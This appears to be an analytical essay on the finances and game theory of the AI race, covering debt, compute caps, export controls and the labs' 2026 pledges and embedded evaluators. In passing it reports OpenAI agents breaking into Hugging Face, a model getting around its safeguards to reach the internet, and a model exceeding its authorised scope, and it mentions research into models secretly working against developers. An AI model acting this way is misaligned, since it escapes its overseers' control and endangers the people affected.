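Companies that spend more cash than they earn have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Together with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, they also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, expects to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027.

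Less is certain about OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until 2027. In February 2026, CNBC cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and had told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Three months earlier, Sam Altman had publicly given a figure of $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that some announced commitments are plans rather than binding obligations.

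Anthropic is in less immediate danger than its commitments suggest. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then sold $26 billion of shares privately to six chip and cloud companies and expected about $79.4 billion from its listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together these come to about $237 billion, more than three times what falls due within a year.

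Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the money would strengthen the company's resolve to take as long as safety requires. New shareholders can't easily overrule him, because the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But lenders and suppliers can demand payment without any votes, and most of the bills come later.

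Investors don't always reward haste either. In October, Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day after it reported slowing advertising sales and kept its spending plan. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* contrasts this with Microsoft, which had kept its spending in check and whose shares barely moved.

### What six months of waiting costs

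Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 8 per cent to build a data centre. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost. If the equipment lasts five years and the building twenty, six months of depreciation comes to $800 million on the equipment and $50 million on the building. Interest adds $400 million, for a total of $1.25 billion, or an eighth of the investment. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the six-month total rises to about $1.8 billion.

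The company pays these costs whether or not it waits, so they are not in themselves a reason to hurry, but waiting reduces its revenue. If the whole data centre stands idle, it brings in no revenue to cover the $1.25 billion. If the company delays only a new model, it can use the chips to run the old one. Suppose six months of sales would bring in $2 billion with the old model and $2.5 billion with the new one. A six-month delay would then cost $500 million, plus the later revenue from any customers who leave for good.

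A pause in training could raise revenue for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at least 66 per cent on training, research and its own use of Claude. It also told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. It could therefore have sold customers some of the compute freed by a pause, at least until competitors' newer models drew them away.

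Fixed payments matter most when a company might run out of cash. Losing a dollar of revenue would cost such a company more than a dollar, because it would also raise the risk of default. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the filing that slower growth could put Anthropic at risk of defaulting on its financing agreements.

In the two-player game of caution and racing, when racing against a cautious rival has a payoff of 3, a developer should be cautious only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will be. If debt lowers the payoff for caution by 0.5, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. If debt lowers it by 1, caution is no better than racing even when the developer is certain that its rival will be cautious.

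Companies in debt can still be cautious. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns even while it was struggling to meet demand, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. But Anthropic had plenty of cash at the time, so this does not show how a company close to default would behave.

### What a rival's data centre reveals

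Although a data centre is hard to hide, outsiders can't easily tell what it is being used for. Daniel Ellsberg could infer something about Soviet aims from the number of Soviet missiles because a missile has few uses. But an AI company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, train a more dangerous model or test the model it has. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for all its work and does not disclose how it divides the pool in advance.

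Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will be cautious. Suppose also that a racing company would announce a huge data centre 90 per cent of the time, and a cautious company with many customers would do so 70 per cent of the time. After such an announcement, the developer should lower its estimate to 64 per cent. If it needed to be 67 per cent sure of the rival's caution to hold back, it will now race, even though the rival may have built the data centre only to sell more of its existing model.

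Announced totals can also mislead because companies count the same equipment more than once. Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google. Both are spending heavily on data centres that Anthropic and others will use. An observer in Beijing who added Anthropic's promises to Amazon's and Google's own spending would overestimate the American build-out.

Some compute orders are easy to cancel. Anthropic's rental from SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can end it with 90 days' notice. A rival that treats the full sum as proof of a long-term plan is overestimating how much the two companies have committed to.

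### A rival or a missed market?

Executives have said they would rather build too much computing capacity than too little. Altman wrote in November 2025 that too little compute was a greater and more likely risk for OpenAI than too much, and noted that the company was already limiting customers' use and holding back products. That is mainly a fear of missing a market, which a company with no rivals could share.

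Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could use surplus data centres for other things. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being out of position when superintelligence arrived would be worse. The fear of being late is hard to separate here from the fear of rivals, because being late hurts a company mostly if another gets there first.

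Anthropic expressed more concern about rivals in its filing, telling investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that lack similar measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI systems begin to improve themselves. Legal caution may explain some of the stated concern, since a company going public has to list what could go wrong.

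These statements suggest that better information about competitors would not remove the urge to build, though better information about demand might. If executives have overestimated the market for AI, they will already owe the money by the time they find out, and they will need the revenue even more.

### Caps on training runs

A cap would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, usually counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. It would slow developers whose next model depends on a much larger training run. But a cap on single runs would do little about the debt, because developers could still use the chips they had already bought for experiments, for longer reasoning by existing models or for serving customers.

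Developers in countries that had not agreed to the cap could ignore it. Others could split one large training run into several that look separate, or train a model on a stronger model's answers. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they were being used for.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap, because they let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The table shows how long it would take before a model that now needs ten times the compute allowed could be trained within the cap.

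| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Time until the model fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |

A cap might stay effective longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that most past algorithmic gains came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that remains true, developers who have to keep their runs small will improve more slowly. But a cap would also give every company a reason to move its best researchers from scaling up training runs to making them more efficient.

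A cap would not necessarily make developers more careful. Restricting resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. A cap could also bring rivals closer together in the race, because the richest could no longer pull ahead by training on more chips. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. The model does not include the benefit of stopping everyone short of a dangerous system, which is the main reason for a cap.

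### Reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold requires developers to tell a government about training runs above a certain size, or to take extra precautions with the resulting models, but it doesn't directly slow them down. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. California has since used the same number in its law on frontier models.

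A developer can stay under a threshold by training slightly less, or by building on someone else's model. Because of algorithmic progress, 10²⁵ operations will achieve in about two years what takes 10²⁶ now, at Ho and colleagues' central estimate. A government therefore has to lower its threshold to keep watching models of a given ability, but raise it to watch only the leaders, because more and more companies can afford a run of any fixed size.

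Reports on training runs could correct developers' false beliefs about their rivals, but only if those developers can see the reports. A confidential report to the US government would not inform a competing American company or the Chinese government. Publishing the size of every run would inform both, but two developers might then discover that they are evenly matched and speed up.

### What export controls have done to Chinese developers

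The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The rules bar direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, but they do not bar remote use, as LaC News24 notes, so a Chinese developer can rent the chips in a data centre abroad. Smugglers have also brought some into China.

The controls have still made compute scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting business customers buy more credit because it was short of servers. Scarcity seems to have limited the company's ability to serve users more than its ability to train a strong model.

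It also shaped how Chinese developers work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, a version that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the original rules. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek's engineers redesigned the training to hide the delay and did many calculations at lower precision to save time. They might have wanted these savings anyway, but the controls made them more valuable. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and others of training on the answers of American models, which is another way to make up for missing chips.

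The best freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are still only about four months behind. The gap might have closed without the controls, so its size doesn't show that they failed. The large American cloud companies also plan to spend far more, so the gap in compute may grow even if the gap in benchmark scores does not.

Chinese officials have responded as if dependence on American chips were itself a danger. In 2025, after the US government again allowed Nvidia to sell its weaker H20 chip in China, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. This fits the snowball effect Rhodium Group describes.

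Controls can therefore lengthen the American lead and make the rivalry more bitter. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5. If controls increase the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.75, the safety level stays at 0.4. If enmity doesn't change, the safety level rises to 0.6. Nobody has measured how much controls change the lead or enmity. A longer lead also helps only if the leader uses it to be careful, and the American companies are close to each other even when China is far behind.

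### What shortages have done

Shortages of chips and electricity have limited AI companies without any law, which makes them a rough test of what limits might do. So far, companies have mostly responded by competing harder for supply. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, for up to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month. Two months later Micron, another large maker, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its own brand to supply bigger customers, especially in AI.

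The need for electricity has led companies into longer commitments. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky among Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic has also promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need. In June 2026, the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A company that connects early gains an advantage over those still in the queue.

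When demand exceeds its supply, Anthropic buys extra compute at short notice, usually at a higher price. It also rents compute from SpaceX, whose own models compete with Claude. Scarcity has made Anthropic dependent on a rival that could give notice to end the rental when it wants the chips back. This dependence might encourage the two companies to cooperate, but there is no sign yet that it has made either more careful.

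Late deliveries led Microsoft to cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, which suggests that shortages slow construction. The shortages may also have slowed the development of new models, which would have given safety researchers more time, though only by accident. Anthropic cited security concerns, not a lack of chips, as its reason for delaying its powerful model.

Companies expect shortages to end, and whoever secures the most supply in the meantime gains on the others. Under a firm legal cap on training, extra chips would not allow a larger run, so companies would have less reason to compete for them. The scramble for memory is therefore good evidence about limits on the number of chips, but weak evidence about limits on their use.

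### Who gains from limits

The main political objection to limits is that they protect the companies already ahead. The objection is most convincing for limits on chip supply. Anthropic, OpenAI and the large cloud companies have signed multi-year contracts, and chip makers have bought shares in their biggest customers. If a government froze the number of advanced chips, a new company would have to buy them from its competitors.

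A cap on training runs would work differently, because it would stop the largest developer first and let the others catch up. The leaders would keep their customers, their data and the models they had already trained. A government might agree to exempt models already above the cap in return for the companies' support, and then nobody else could legally match those models.

Reporting rules cost a large company little, but a small one might have to hire people to comply. A high compute threshold exempts small developers, at least until compute becomes cheap enough for them to exceed it. Export controls are designed to protect American companies.

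These advantages could reduce the danger if companies rush less when they have fewer competitors, as Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect. But companies that gain from limits also have a reason to exaggerate the threat that justifies those limits.

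## Whether promises and outside checks change what rivals do

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies agreed publicly that their industry should slow down. The companies' actions afterward are the closest thing yet to a real-world test of the two explanations, although too much else was happening to rule out other causes.

If developers were racing mainly because each doubted that its rivals would slow down, a believable promise to slow down from one should have led the others to do the same. Promises should have had little effect if developers were racing mainly for the rewards, at least until a law backed by inspections made moving fast less rewarding.

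The promise has to be believable because even a developer that means to race gains when its rival slows down, and so has a reason to call for a slowdown. In the two-player game, the developer thinks there is a 0.7 probability that its rival will be cautious, and needs 0.8 before it will be cautious itself. Suppose a cautious rival would call for a slowdown 90 per cent of the time and a racing one 70 per cent of the time. After such a call, the developer should raise its estimate only to 0.75, so it keeps racing. Suppose the rival instead delays its own next model, which a cautious rival would do half the time and a racing one 20 per cent of the time. The estimate then rises from 0.7 to 0.85, and the developer slows down if it can tell that the delay is real.

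### Five months of promises and delays

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By mid-August, employees of leading AI companies were calling for slower development in the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and both OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) likened the mood to a caution flag in a motor race, although no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

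On September 11, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he still worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. A player in an assurance game who did not trust the others would say much the same.

The next day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, but left the other two to be taken jointly.

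Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

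Later in September, an OpenAI model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then delayed training its most powerful models. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

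On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve.

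### What the rivals matched

The companies matched each other's promises within hours. The promise to admit evaluators is the clearest case, because Anthropic made it without conditions and Altman followed at once. But admitting evaluators is much easier for a company than pausing, since it doesn't delay any product. OpenAI also took two months to begin, and gave its evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

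Even this matching may have come from incentives rather than trust. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A company that copies a rival to avoid losing staff is responding to an incentive, whatever it believes about the rival's intentions.

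The pauses are harder to interpret. OpenAI's September pause began within two weeks of Altman's reply to Amodei, but the company had a security failure of its own in between. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's, and Amodei attributed it to the need for better security and alignment. Anthropic may have found it easier to wait once OpenAI had paused, but neither company has described its delay as a response to the other's.

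Some evidence counts against that reading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on the announcement, recalls that Anthropic had pledged by June to slow down only if every rival did the same. By the autumn, Anthropic was delaying without that condition, although not all its rivals had slowed down. A change in its view of the danger would explain this better than greater trust. However, the earlier pledge may have been for a longer slowdown, which would have been harder to carry out alone.

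Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's capability index, which is seven weeks. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These moves increase safety effort more directly than the delay does.

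Google fits the belief explanation poorly. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said he supports slowing down, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is a weak source for the exact number, but mainstream outlets had covered Google's announcement of the first of these models on 30 September. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing their most advanced models after September, explaining that they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop. Anthropic launched one ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more ten days before it listed its shares. These launches don't break any promise, because a company can launch finished models while it delays the next one. But they suggest that the companies slowed down least in the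 part of their work that brings in sales.

On 30 November, after eleven weeks of public agreement, OpenAI wrote that it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Altman had expressed the same doubt to his staff. The promises never created enough trust for the record to show what the companies would do if they trusted each other.

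The two companies' explanations support different answers. OpenAI stresses what it cannot know about its rivals and wants the laboratories to agree on standards, while Amodei stresses commercial pressure and wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Penalties might be unnecessary in an assurance game, where a company that trusts the others wants to comply, but the plan would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", which is a reason to worry that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

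### Accidents and self-interest

The accidents make it hard to credit promises for OpenAI's pause. They gave the company more reason to slow down whatever its rivals did, so it might well have paused even if Amodei had written nothing. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

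The accidents also changed beliefs, though not about rivals. Amodei wrote in September that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If developers had underestimated how easily they could lose control of their agents, the accidents corrected a misperception about what winning the race would bring. Some of the restraint that followed would then support a version of the belief explanation that differs from Altman's worry about coordination.

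Leading companies may also gain from a slowdown. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models said in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that the company with the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all say they support slowing down in some form, while several smaller companies object, roughly as we would expect if each company were acting in its own interest.

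Self-interest explains a call for a joint freeze better than it explains a delay by one company, because a joint freeze preserves a lead while delaying alone lets rivals catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than either of Amodei's essays, if it set the company back as much as he says.

Outsiders can't easily check the cost. Siegler mentions other possible reasons for the summer's pauses, including controlling spending and a shortage of compute. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about the delay, in the risk section of its filing, and reasons that it must have delayed something, since a false statement there would carry legal penalties. Tech Trenches also takes a rise of about 7 per cent in Anthropic's shares on 30 November as a sign that investors saw no cost, but the rise is poor evidence either way because investors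 had known about the delay for a month and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

The companies may also have been preparing for new laws. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. A company that expects rules soon can gain by adopting mild ones early and presenting them as a model. If the companies were preparing in this way, the prospect of a law had begun to change their incentives before Congress voted.

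### What evaluators can tell a rival

An outside check can give rivals reason to believe a promise, but only if the result becomes public. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a testing organisation, goes furthest. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

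METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the architecture of the models. Anthropic also considers details of its compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A rival that reads METR's reports could learn whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, but not how close Anthropic is to its next model. Revealing the first may be safer than revealing the second, because two developers that discover they are level may both speed up.

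OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The terms vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site, reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
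- METR will run two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a narrower scope than it had proposed.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but others make similar criticisms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (reprinted in HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments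 exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

METR now has agreements with both companies, so it might eventually tell each whether the other's standards are comparable, which OpenAI complains it doesn't know. One obstacle is confidentiality. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. The difference in access is another obstacle, because a favourable report from people who saw only what a company chose to show them should raise a rival's trust less than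 one from people who could look where they liked.

Evaluators also need time. Two METR employees and a third researcher who investigated the Hugging Face incident initially had two days at OpenAI and ended up with six. They had so much material to examine that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three said the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which banks cannot do. If either company came under financial pressure, it could restrict the evaluators' access when rivals most needed the information.

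### Audits, incidents and training runs

Other checks would tell rivals different things.

| Check | What a rival could learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company follows its safety rules and carries out a promised delay | Architecture, customers, most details of compute and training |
| Audits of risk reports | Whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims | Whatever the company left out |
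| Incident reports | How often control fails, and how dangerous current systems are | Incidents the company missed or kept quiet |
| Verification of training runs | When a large run starts and how big it is | The model's abilities, and gains from small experiments |
| Published perplexity | How fast a company's models improve at predicting text | Gains from reasoning, and all safety effort |

An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor may demand. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits but doubts that a law could specify risk reports in a way that keeps a reluctant company from easily gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy for its own use.

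Incident reports are better at correcting beliefs about the danger than beliefs about a rival. They can even mislead companies about a rival, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not. A rival that only counted reports would mistake the more careful company for the more reckless one.

Above all, a promised delay needs verification of training runs. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Outsiders also need the company's permission to announce when training begins. The embedded METR team might be able to confirm the date. Another of Anthropic's new rules is also hard to verify. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, although it may use it for safety research. Anthropic itself decides whether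 research counts as safety or capability work.

OpenAI has chosen to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict the next piece of a text, and calls it the nearest thing to a model's IQ. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that developers cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two equally good models each give the same passage a probability of one in 2⁸⁰⁰. The model that cuts the passage into 250 pieces has a perplexity of 2^(800/250), or about 9, while the one that cuts it into 200 has a perplexity of 2^(800/200), or 16.

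Laboratories could solve that problem by measuring per character on an agreed text, but they would still be disclosing how capable their models are, not how cautious the laboratories are. Outsiders also can't confirm OpenAI's figures, because they come from its own internal code. A common measure could help with an agreement, since companies can only agree to limit capability if they all calculate it in the same way. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards such a measure.

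### Rules that bind everyone

Amodei now argues that voluntary action is not enough. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and two limits on the pace of development. The first would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, except for safety work. If such models arrived every three months, a 90-day wait would keep companies from using any of them to build the next one. The second would bar companies from training or deploying models beyond a certain capability without adequate safeguards.

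When Anthropic alone waits 14 days, it loses that time to its rivals, whereas a law would make them wait too. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Until a law exists, companies that agree among themselves to slow down face legal risk. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that paid subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result. Google's releases that autumn weigh against the claim that such a deal was in force. Still, American antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors, so a company that slows down alone takes little legal risk. A company that tells a rival "we will wait if you do" takes more, even though that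 is the most useful thing it could say in an assurance game. Amodei had acknowledged in his first essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed that companies pause together if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. A public trigger would leave companies less room to bargain over when to release products, though the pause itself would still restrict competition.

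The smaller companies' objections apply to some slowdowns more than others. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told NPR that a blanket slowdown arranged privately would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and customers. That is a good argument against freezing every company at its current level, but a limit on capability, such as a cap on training runs, would let Bellamy's institute catch up. The safeguards required above the limit could still be too expensive for a small company. Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting to write the rules, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused it of "regulatory capture" in 2025. Economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees because he thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is loud and the public is wary of the industry.

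### The White House and China

President Trump accepts outside checks but not a slowdown. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. Trump has called fears of AI escaping control overblown and written that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

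How much a slowdown would help China depends on its length. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, and less if their progress depends partly on American advances. A year's delay could use up all of it.

The United States and China have held talks on AI, but neither is known to have restrained its development. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. An incident channel could prevent one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But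 it would not reveal what either country is training, so it would do little to correct either country's beliefs about a secret project in the other.

Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has called for a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until the US and Chinese governments can both ensure that humans keep control. Amodei thinks any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be militarily decisive. A limited agreement would require less trust because a country would lose less if it complied and the other cheated.

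Amodei still describes a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, distrust of China keeps him from supporting one, and good enough verification could change his mind. If he would not, he would want to continue developing AI even if he were certain that China had stopped.
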